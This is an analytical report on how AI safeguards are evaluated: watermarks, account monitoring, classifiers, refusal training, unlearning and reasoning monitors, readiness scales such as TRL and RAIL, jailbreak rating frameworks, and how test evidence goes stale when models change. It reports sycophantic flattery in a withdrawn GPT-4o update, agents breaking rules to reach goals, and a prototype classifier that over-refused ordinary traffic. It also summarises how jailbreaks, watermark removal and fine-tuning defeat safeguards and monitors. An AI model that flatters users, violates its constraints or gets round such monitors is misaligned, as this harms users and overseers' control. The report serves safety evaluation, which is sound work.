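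Researchers have mostly tested whether a mark survives tampering. Bengio and colleagues report in the November 2025 update that fairly simple editing can remove, forge or degrade watermarks, and that defences lag behind adaptive attacks. Even a mark that nobody attacks is useful only if enough developers add one:

share detected = share marked × share of marks that survive × share the detector recognises

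If 60% of generated images carried a mark, 80% of those marks survived copying and compression, and the detector recognised 95% of the surviving marks, it would find about 46% of the images, although a company that tested only its detector would report 95%.

The missing images are unlikely to be a random sample. People who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material most often use modified open-weight models, and anyone able to modify a model may also be able to turn off its watermark. For this kind of material, the Singapore Consensus identifies standardisation and adoption as the main barriers to watermarking and detection tools, and better laboratory results would not remove these barriers.

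### Account-level detection

In account-level detection, a developer looks for misuse across a user's conversations, including harmful tasks split into innocent pieces, so that it can close the account. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 report that some misuse is still hard to detect and that enforcement can hinder legitimate safety research.

Monitoring has faced more known attackers in real use than any other technique in this section. Anthropic's many bans are evidence that its monitoring works at least some of the time, although the company needed outside tips to find the Russian and Kenyan operations.

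A developer could estimate the share of misuse campaigns it catches by paying testers to imitate real ones without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught 24 of 30 campaigns, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. The testers would have to use several accounts and work for weeks, as real operators do, and they would need harmless targets, such as computer systems built for the test. This would make the test expensive, but the developer would know the total number of campaigns, which misuse reports don't provide.

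### The furthest test of each technique

The table gives the most realistic condition each technique has reached in the evidence discussed so far. Realistic conditions do not guarantee a strong test. For example, watermarks and account monitoring are in active use, but their developers know little about what these techniques miss.

| Technique | Furthest condition | Main result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
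| Classifiers | a month of shadow deployment | flagged 0.05% of exchanges; share of harm caught unknown | Anthropic |
| Refusal training | live conversations before and after an update | bad answers on sensitive subjects fell by 65–80%, with other safeguards also changing | OpenAI |
| Data filtering | deliberate fine-tuning of an open-weight model | stayed below high-capability thresholds; effect of filtering unknown | OpenAI |
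| Unlearning | fine-tuning attacks in the laboratory | no tested method prevented relearning | *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* |
| Internal-state detectors | active use in Gemini; error rates from stored tests | missed 8.58% of plain attacks and 42.46% of disguised ones | Google DeepMind |
| Written-reasoning monitors | recorded real conversations | found some suspicious reasoning; misses unknown | OpenAI |
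| Watermarks | active use; tampering tested separately | simple editing can remove or forge them | companies; outside researchers |
| Account-level detection | active use against real attackers | led to many bans; misses unknown | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Developers ran most of the tests that took place in realistic conditions, because they control the traffic and the accounts. Outsiders did much of the work on unlearning and watermark removal, which requires only a downloaded model or a watermarked file.

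### What companies promise to test

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies describe how they plan to control the most serious risks. They could set a standard for the evidence a safeguard needs before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

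The scores were low for deployment measures, the safeguards against misuse of a released model.

| Criterion | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment measures overall | 40% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Proof that measures meet their thresholds | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Outside verification | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |

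No company supplied the proof. The six that scored 25% did so mainly by promising or describing some kind of test. OpenAI and G42 mentioned outside verification but did not require it.

No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. This partly explains the missing proof, since nobody can prove a safeguard meets a threshold its developer has not stated. Suppose Anthropic had promised fewer than one high-risk jailbreak per 1,000 hours of expert attack. Its red-teamers found one in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 0.6 per 1,000. That rate is below the limit, but its 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.2 per 1,000, so an auditor could reasonably have asked for a longer test.

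Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments rather than their practice. A company could score well and still break its promises, and thorough testing would not raise its score unless it had promised to do that testing. The low scores show that outsiders can't use the frameworks to hold a company to a particular result, but they don't show that the safeguards are weak.

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 found that companies' safety frameworks had become more complete but still lacked most of what had been missing. Seven reviewers graded the companies on evidence available up to 3 June. Anthropic received the best grade for its framework, a B−, partly for committing to outside reviews of its risk reports. The reviewers still found that companies rarely set quantitative thresholds and that almost none obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. The Index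 uses letter grades and different criteria, so it cannot be used to calculate how much the 2025 percentages have risen.

Numerical risk thresholds in a safety framework aren't enough by themselves. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI, the developer of Grok, has quantitative thresholds for the biological and chemical risk that remains after safeguards. The framework does not tie them to particular threats or explain which safeguards should be used in response, and the reviewers considered them effectively non-binding. In tests that summer, FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in any of the other three leading models.

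The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause if risks became too high. If a company may continue after a safeguard fails, on the grounds that its competitors are no more careful, even an excellent test might not change its decision to release.

### Evidence that developers do not publish

Developers can fairly say that outsiders see only part of their evidence. OpenAI's framework provides for an internal Safeguards Report covering each route to severe harm, the measured effectiveness of the safeguards and the remaining risk. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private, since a list of attacks that a classifier misses would help attackers, and examples from live traffic could expose users.

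Some of the missing evidence may not exist. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their risk management under an international scheme. The analysis found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

What outsiders can infer from silence depends on a company's habits. Suppose they think a safeguard is equally likely to be good or bad, and the company publishes 60% of its good results but only 20% of its bad ones. If it publishes nothing about this safeguard, the chance that the result was good falls from 50% to

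0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 33%

If the company published only 10% of good results and 5% of bad ones, the chance would fall only to about 49%. Silence is therefore a warning sign mainly when a company usually publishes its successes, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from it when a company seldom publishes.

Deploying a safeguard is some evidence that the developer thinks it works, but weaker evidence when the safeguard is cheap. Google could sensibly deploy a probe that costs almost nothing to run even if it stopped only careless attackers. Anthropic's first classifiers cost more to run, so deploying them was a better sign of confidence, although it might also have reflected caution.

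A developer could publish totals without describing a successful attack, such as how long experts attacked a safeguard, how many planted campaigns its monitors caught and how many legitimate requests it blocked. Results for each attack technique would be riskier to publish, because attackers could use them to decide where to start. If the developer had set a threshold for the safeguard, an outside assessor could check those results in confidence and publish only whether the safeguard met it.

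## Readiness scales for grading the evidence

If an assessor publishes only whether a safeguard passed, readers need to know what a pass means. Space and defence engineers usually grade a technology by its Technology Readiness Level (TRL), a number from 1 to 9 for how far it has advanced from an idea to routine use. NASA introduced the scale. The European Commission and defence agencies later adopted it for funding and purchasing decisions because it is simple and applies to any field, according to Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*.

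A technology's readiness level depends mainly on the most realistic setting in which it has worked. A "relevant environment" reproduces the conditions that matter most in use, as a vacuum chamber does for a satellite part. The table shows NASA's levels next to a machine-learning version by Lavin and colleagues, using the approximate matches that Vasquez and colleagues suggest.

| NASA level | Evidence | Machine-learning level | Evidence |
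|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | 0 | Theory without experiments |
| 2 | Researchers have proposed a use for them | 1 | Exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 3 | Experiments or analysis show that the critical function can work | 2 | Proof of principle on benchmarks or simulated data |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | 3 | Prototype-quality code |
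| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | 4 | Proof of concept on noisy real data |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | 5 | The model works as part of a larger workflow |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real environment | 6–7 | Development and integration of the product |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests | 8 | Deployment tests, such as a shadow deployment |
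| 9 | The finished system has succeeded in real missions | 9 | Use with monitoring and maintenance |

### Adaptations for AI

Lavin and colleagues added review gates between levels. Before a project advances, reviewers from several disciplines check whether it has met the criteria for its current level. A standard record, the TRL Card, documents its progress. The scale also includes "switchbacks", planned returns to a lower level. If a model fails on new data in a field trial, the team can return it to the research stage and take it through the levels again. At the top level, the developer has to keep monitoring the system for changes in its data and performance, whereas a NASA technology reaches level 9 through successful missions.

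A further difficulty for military buyers is that an AI component can work well in a demonstration and fail in conditions unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that such a component might reach TRL 7 before anyone discovers the weakness. They propose adding five criteria to the readiness levels.

| Criterion | What assessors would check |
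|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system keeps to its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement |
| Justified confidence | Whether tests in varied and hostile conditions give good reason to trust it |
| Governance | Whether people are accountable for it, monitor it and can shut it down |
| Data readiness | Whether the training and test data are accurate and varied enough for the mission |
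| Human readiness | Whether its users understand its abilities and limits |

A system must meet a minimum standard on every criterion, so excellent test results cannot make up for poor oversight. The standard would vary with the mission. Browne and Bailey suggest that a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a lethal weapon. The extra criteria can change a grade drastically. Vasquez and colleagues report that in related case studies by Browne and others, commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on an AI readiness scale.

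RAIL, published in August 2026, uses language models to assign a level automatically. Its scale combines a European Commission adaptation of the TRLs with the work of Lavin and colleagues and a set of criteria about data and algorithms. It grades a project from a written description in four steps:

1. One model gives the project a level from 1 to 9 for the most realistic setting in which it has demonstrably worked. Plans do not count.
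2. Six other models each look for one kind of weakness: in the project's specification, its access to data, the quality of the data, the legal right to use them, the necessary expert knowledge and the algorithm. Each model sets a cap of 9, 6 or 4, where 9 means no cap, and must quote the passage that justifies any lower one.
3. An ordinary computer program takes the lowest of these numbers.
4. A final model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

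The third step is

level = min(*l*, *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>6</sub>, *r*)

where *l* is the level from the first step, the *c* values are the six caps, and *r* is 7 for a system in a regulated field without stated certification and 9 otherwise. For example, a thesis on detecting tomatoes started at level 5. The data-quality model then found a sentence admitting that the validation images were unevenly divided between classes, and the thesis dropped to level 4.

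Vasquez and colleagues tested the method on ten master's and doctoral theses. They also had a single language model grade the same theses in one step, using each of three scales.

| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| TRL adapted for AI, single model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| RAIL's scale, single model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| RAIL's scale, full panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

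The single model's grades averaged 1.5 levels higher on the adapted TRL scale than on the original scale, and two theses rose by three levels. One thesis reached level 7 because its algorithm had reconstructed one physical object with a real camera. The high grades are probably wrong, since student projects are seldom prototypes in operational use. Without expert grades for comparison, the test cannot show that RAIL's own grades are correct. It does show that readers need to know the scale and grading rules to interpret a level.

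RAIL also applies no cap when a description leaves out information, such as data quality. This is reasonable for a short thesis summary, but it would be a poor rule for safeguards, because a developer that never measured how many attacks got through would have no bad result to report and would therefore avoid a cap.

### The lack of a scale for safety techniques

All these scales grade whole AI systems or projects. Vasquez and colleagues also review versions for clinical AI, maternal health, public bodies and businesses, none of which grades safety techniques. No established readiness scale appears to exist for techniques such as refusal training, classifiers or unlearning.

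FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards comes close to a readiness scale because it concerns the safeguards themselves, but it has only two results, pass and fail. A safeguard that barely withstands known attacks would get the same result as one that experts could not defeat in months. The standard also applies to finished models, so it is little help in judging whether a laboratory technique is ready for a trial.

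Adapting a system scale to safeguards takes more than renaming the levels. Lavin and colleagues grade a system by its least mature essential part, which makes sense when every part has to work. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, for instance, a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so a weak first stage limits the whole system.

Grading a system by its weakest part suits parts that depend on each other, but not separate layers of defence, because an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose a developer adds an experimental monitor at level 4 to a product that already has a classifier at level 9. If assessors treated both as essential, the product's grade would fall from 9 to 4, even though attackers would face an extra obstacle. A scale for safeguards would therefore need a rule for deciding which parts depend on each other and which provide separate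 protection.

### Grades for audits, jailbreaks and releases

Several newer schemes concern AI safety more directly, but they do not measure how far a safety technique has been proven. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the confidence that an outside audit provides. At AAL-1, the most rigorous level in current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. An audit at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company.

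Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

An assurance level describes how certain an audit's findings are, whether or not they favor the safeguard. An auditor at AAL-4 might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a classifier misses half of all attacks. A test can also be realistic and still leave outsiders to take its result on trust. Anthropic, for example, measured its 0.05% flag rate on live traffic but published no outside audit of the figure. A buyer would want to know both how realistic the test was and who checked the result.

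The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft from November 2026, grades individual attacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that it covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood.

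| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a knowledgeable person to guide it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
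| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other components can change the rating. The Forum is accepting comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

Anthropic had published a similar scale for cyber jailbreaks when Claude Fable 5 returned to the market. The scale adds four scores to reach a provisional severity level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability receives the lowest level without further scoring.

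On both scales, capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw would have scored highly if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

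These rules bear on the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic's tests indicated that less capable models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If so, the bypass had a capability gain of zero and would fall into Anthropic's lowest category. The rule favours the position Anthropic took during the suspension, but it is still sensible, because a government does little to reduce harm by withdrawing a model if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

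However, a moving baseline also makes a jailbreak's score depend on competitors' models. If another company released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the score for a serious jailbreak of the first company's model could drop to zero, even though the first company's safeguard was no stronger. Ratings of individual jailbreaks are therefore better for deciding how urgently to respond than for grading a safeguard. They could still help define a target, such as experts finding no jailbreak with a capability gain of 2 or more in 1,000 hours of attack, provided the baseline stayed the same during the test.

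OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages for a model: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review to advance. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important as access widens.

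These reviews determine what a model may do next, but they have no published readiness levels. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. The reviews may involve the company's Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The company has delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. When a model does advance, outsiders learn that it passed but not by how much. A published readiness level would show them what the safeguards had already done.

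### Placing three techniques on NASA's scale

An assessor has to decide what a technique is supposed to do before giving it a level. Refusal training reaches level 9 if its function is to make a chatbot decline plainly harmful requests. Commercial chatbots have used it for years, and in tests many models decline most such requests. Level 8 would be too low, because it describes a finished system that has passed its tests but has not yet been proven in operation.

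If their function is to stop some requests for help with weapons, the output classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude in May 2025 also belong at level 9, because they work in the finished product. A year later, one of the company's biology classifiers blocked a real request connected with research on making a virus more transmissible, although the people behind it continued elsewhere.

The newer two-stage classifier belongs at level 7, based on its December 2025 trial. It ran on live traffic for a month but did not block anything, so it resembled a prototype operating in its real environment. Vasquez and colleagues also list shadow deployment on live data as evidence for level 7. The classifier's level would rise if the same version then worked well while blocking requests.

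Unlearning's level depends on its intended function. If the function is to hide knowledge from people who ask ordinary questions, unlearning reaches level 4, because researchers have built models that do this in the laboratory. A strict assessor might choose level 3, since the tests rarely include the other parts of a product. If the function is to remove knowledge permanently, unlearning is only at level 2. Researchers have proposed this use, but a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, so they have not shown that the critical function works.

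| Technique | Function | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Decline plainly harmful requests | 9 | Years of use in commercial chatbots |
| Output classifier, from May 2025 | Stop some help with weapons | 9 | Active use in Claude |
| Two-stage classifier, December 2025 | Stop some help with weapons | 7 | A month on live traffic without blocking |
| Unlearning | Hide knowledge from ordinary questions | 4 | Works in laboratory models |
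| Unlearning | Remove knowledge permanently | 2 | Fine-tuning restores the knowledge |

### How a defeated safeguard can reach level 9

Refusal training is at level 9, the highest in the table, even though attackers regularly defeat it. A technique can reach that level through wide use alone if its function is modest, but many readers would take level 9 to mean that it is reliable against anyone.

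Safeguards at the same readiness level can differ widely in how hard they are to defeat. All four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard were on sale with safeguards in operation, so an assessor could put each set of safeguards at level 9. Yet *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the cost of defeating them differed by more than a hundredfold. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the successful jailbreaks were made from parts that a person could find in about fifteen minutes of searching on Google.

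NASA's scale works better for spacecraft than for AI safeguards, partly because spacecraft failures are easier to notice. A heat shield failure usually ends the mission, whereas a user who gets a harmful answer because a safeguard failed may tell nobody. A safeguard can therefore seem to work for years despite many undetected failures.

Spacecraft also operate in an environment that does not adapt to them, so a heat shield that has survived ten flights will probably survive a similar eleventh. AI safeguards, however, face attackers who learn and can share what they find. A safeguard may even have worked so far because few capable people have tried to defeat it.

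Suppose a safeguard handles a billion requests in a year, and 900 of the 1,000 determined attackers among its users succeed. The safeguard has failed against 90% of the people it most needed to stop. But if its developer learns of only three failures, the recorded failure rate is one in more than 300 million requests. Another billion ordinary requests would lower that rate without making the safeguard any stronger.

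### Adding a score for effectiveness

One possible repair is to keep the readiness level and add a separate score for how well the technique resists attack. A simple version could look like this:

| Score | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unknown | Nobody has adequately measured what gets through |
| 0 | It often fails against plain requests |
| 1 | It stops most plain requests but not well-known attacks |
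| 2 | It stops most well-known attacks |
| 3 | Skilled attackers who adapt to it need substantial effort to defeat it |

"Unknown" has to be separate from 0. Otherwise a developer that tested its safeguard and found it weak would get the same score as one that never tested its safeguard. If an untested safeguard received a neutral score, as it would under RAIL's rule about silence, the developer would have a reason not to test it.

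Refusal training as a general technique would get a 1. Models trained this way decline most plain requests, but many published attacks still work on some of these models. Anthropic's output classifier would provisionally get a 2, because a candidate version from May 2025 blocked 98.3% of previously successful attacks, though the deployed version may be somewhat weaker. The two-stage classifier would get a 3, since red-teamers found only one high-risk jailbreak and no universal ones. Unlearning would get a 1 for hiding knowledge.

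| Technique | Readiness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 9 | 1 |
| Output classifier, from May 2025 | 9 | 2, provisionally |
| Two-stage classifier, December 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| Unlearning, for hiding knowledge | 4 | 1 |

The additional score corrects the most misleading part of the grade, which is that a high readiness level can be mistaken for strong resistance to attack. Refusal training still has the highest readiness level, but the table now shows that the two-stage classifier scores higher on resisting attack. This difference also gives developers a practical reason to finish testing the newer classifier rather than rely on the more familiar refusal training.

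A safeguard could still score well by blocking almost everything. Anthropic's 2025 prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack, enough for a score of 3, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Graders therefore have to report how much legitimate use a safeguard blocks alongside its effectiveness, or set a limit on how much it may block.

The scores also combine results against very different attackers. Unlearning might work well against a curious user of a hosted chatbot and fail against someone who can download and fine-tune the model. Averaging these results would produce a grade that was wrong for both attackers.

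### Stating the threat, domain and version

A more precise grade would name the attackers, the subject and the exact version tested. A single grade for all of Grok 4.5's safeguards, for example, would hide that they are cheaper to break in cybersecurity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking them at $58 overall but only $24 in cybersecurity alone.

Under RAIL, assessors grade a project on what its developer claims it can do. If the evidence covers only part of the claim, they assign the level it supports for the whole claim, which is usually lower. For example, a developer that claimed protection against all misuse could not get a high level after testing only questions about chemical weapons, though the same evidence might justify a high level for a claim about chemical weapons alone.

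A developer can exploit this rule by narrowing its claim until the safeguard passes. For example, "Level 9 against people who ask once, in English, without disguising the request" may be true but almost worthless. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the threats in advance and requiring a result for each. FAR.AI's five domains would be a reasonable start, although the body would need to add adaptive attacks to FAR.AI's fixed ones.

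Grading a technique separately for every combination of, say, five domains, three kinds of attacker and four versions of a model would require 60 grades. Most would be blank at present. The blanks would show buyers and regulators where nobody has tested the technique, but few people choosing a chatbot would read a table of that size.

Naming the threat fixes the original flaw only when the scale also includes an effectiveness score, because the threat specifies what the safeguard is scored against. If level 9 still requires only that a safeguard be in use where skilled attackers are present, refusal training could qualify even while those attackers are succeeding.

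The two changes could be combined in a short record similar to Lavin and colleagues' TRL Card. For the two-stage classifier, it might contain the following:

| Entry | Two-stage classifier |
|---|---|
| Version | Final system, protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Domain | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Threat | Red-teamers seeking one method that works on eight forbidden questions |
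| Readiness | 7, after a month of shadow deployment in December 2025 |
| Effectiveness | 3, with one high-risk jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours |
| Legitimate use blocked | No more than 0.05% of exchanges |
| Still unknown | Share of real harmful requests it would stop |
| Source | Anthropic's own measurements |

The last two rows are as important as the grades. Anthropic has not published how much real harm the system would catch, and a high readiness level and a high effectiveness score could easily obscure that gap. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding stops being valid.

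### One number or a full record

The argument for a single number is mainly practical. A government buying software may have to compare 20 products, and many of its officials will not be specialists. They can write "level 7 or higher" into a contract much more easily than they can evaluate each product's record. The TRL scale probably spread from NASA to other fields for this reason.

A numerical grade can also make weak results harder to hide. In a long report, a company can put its best result on the first page and its worst in an appendix. Under a minimum rule like RAIL's, one serious weakness lowers the whole grade, however good the other results are. The company would have to fix the weakness or explain why it should not count.

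However, a numerical grade usually looks more precise than the judgements behind it. Vasquez and colleagues note that an earlier language-model assistant matched experts' TRL grades exactly for only four of eight prototypes and missed by more than one level for one of them. The steps between levels are also unequal. Moving from level 1 to level 2 may take a few small experiments, while moving from 7 to 8 means finishing and qualifying an entire system. Averaging levels, as in the comparison of the ten theses, treats these steps as equal.

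A single number would also become a target. If a contract required level 9, a developer could reach it fastest by deploying a mediocre safeguard everywhere. The minimum rule would reduce this incentive if it included effectiveness. For example, assessors could multiply the effectiveness score by three, to put it on a scale up to 9, and then take the lower of that score and the readiness level.

| Technique | Readiness | Effectiveness × 3 | Single grade |
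|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Output classifier, from May 2025 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Two-stage classifier, December 2025 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Unlearning, for hiding knowledge | 4 | 3 | 3 |

This order is more sensible than the one on NASA's scale, and wide use can no longer make up for weakness under attack. But refusal training and unlearning now have the same grade, although refusal training works in products used by millions of people and unlearning has been tested only in the laboratory. A developer that removed refusal training because of its 3 would let through many plain harmful requests that the training currently stops. For unlearning, a 3 would be a reason to do more research, and developers would rarely have to consider removing it because few products depend on it.

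A single grade is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for a specified threat, especially for buyers who cannot assess the evidence themselves. But a developer deciding which safeguard to improve, combine with another or remove needs the full record, including the entries that are still blank, not just a single grade.

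## What happens to the evidence when a system changes

A test covers one version of a safeguard, protecting one model during one period, but commercial products change often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name. Whether a test from before an update is still good evidence about the updated product depends on what changed.

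### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Evidence it undermines most | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Benchmark scores, red-teaming, replay forecasts, and results for detectors that read the old model's internal state | Results for a classifier that reads only text, if the new model's answers look similar |
| The product around the model changes, for example its system prompt, tools or memory | Tests of the complete product, and flag rates in live use | Tests of the model alone |
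| The developer retrains a safeguard | Red-teaming results and flag rates for the old safeguard | Tests of the model without that safeguard |
| Users or attackers change while the system stays the same | Live failure rates and flag rates, and estimates of how long attackers need | Scores on fixed prompts, although they predict less about real use |

Changes in users are easy to overlook because the system still gets the same score when its developer repeats an old test. One Anthropic classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of graduate-level biology questions. If such questions rose from one exchange in 500 to one in 100, these false flags would rise from about 0.04% to 0.18% of all exchanges, even though nobody had changed the classifier.

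Memory can change how a product behaves without any decision by its developer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a system may store misleading material from one conversation and later treat it as established knowledge. After a few months, the same product could behave differently for two users, and a test with an empty memory would not show how it behaves for either of them. Their article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how often this happens.

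### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, although the update had done well in most of the company's checks. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The results for individual changes were therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave with all of them.

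| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on prepared prompts | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | People may like an answer because it flatters them |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing |

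OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these focused on direct harm by malicious users. The company weighed the favourable numbers against the testers' unease and released the update.

A larger trial would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it would only have measured approval more precisely, and approval was the wrong thing to measure. The trial also shared a weakness with the training, since both relied partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A test is more likely to catch a training error if it measures something the training did not reward.

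OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and feedback had made its sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure could affect many people.

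Afterwards, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence is probably the most important of these changes, because the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had before release. But it will be hard to apply, because some tester will find something slightly wrong with almost any update, and OpenAI's account includes no rule for how much unease should block a launch.

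### From one model version to the next

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that ChatGPT's behaviour had shifted within a few months. Newer studies have given successive models the same test and found no steady improvement in safety.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their successors, with 726 adversarial prompts. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against the older GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models than against their predecessors. The newer GPT and Claude models also gave far fewer outright refusals, which may explain part of the increase in successful attacks. Each test was a single message sent through the company's programming interface, so the study doesn't cover long conversations or the complete chat products.

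Results for AI agents are similarly mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an agent breaks rules to reach a goal. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. It rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and both increases were too large to be plausibly due to chance.

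Companies can also move in opposite directions on the same problem. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on unambiguously harmful topics, whereas in August 2025 even the model that tried least often did so in about a quarter of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

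Other research suggests that safety is more stable. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from one family tend to refuse at similar rates. On a hate speech benchmark, the over-refusal rate was 6.62% for Llama-2-7B and 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and both models almost never complied with harmful requests. *JailMeter* (2026) tests 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and reports that the attacks are generally less effective on newer models.

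These results and the less reassuring ones can both be true if ordinary refusals and resistance to known attacks are more stable than resistance to new attacks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that only 1.4–7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation of Google's Gemma models also worked on another, yet the third generation was the easiest to attack in all three runs. A developer who tried only the old attacks on that generation could have concluded that it was safer.

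Small changes can also affect how well a model resists attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that resistance rose with one Claude release and mostly fell back with a minor update. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers replaced only the safety training data of a group of small models, and average vulnerability fell from 0.49 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had publicly predicted that it would rise, so even people who know exactly what they changed may need a test to learn the effect.

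### Linking a test to the product in use

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a published test describes the system they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none let an outsider verify that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and some of its figures for dangerous abilities came from other internal versions.

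A product name doesn't reliably identify a model because companies reuse names for different models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Eight of the nine companies published release notes, but only two marked changes relevant to safety. The same model can also have different safeguards depending on where a customer buys it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks.

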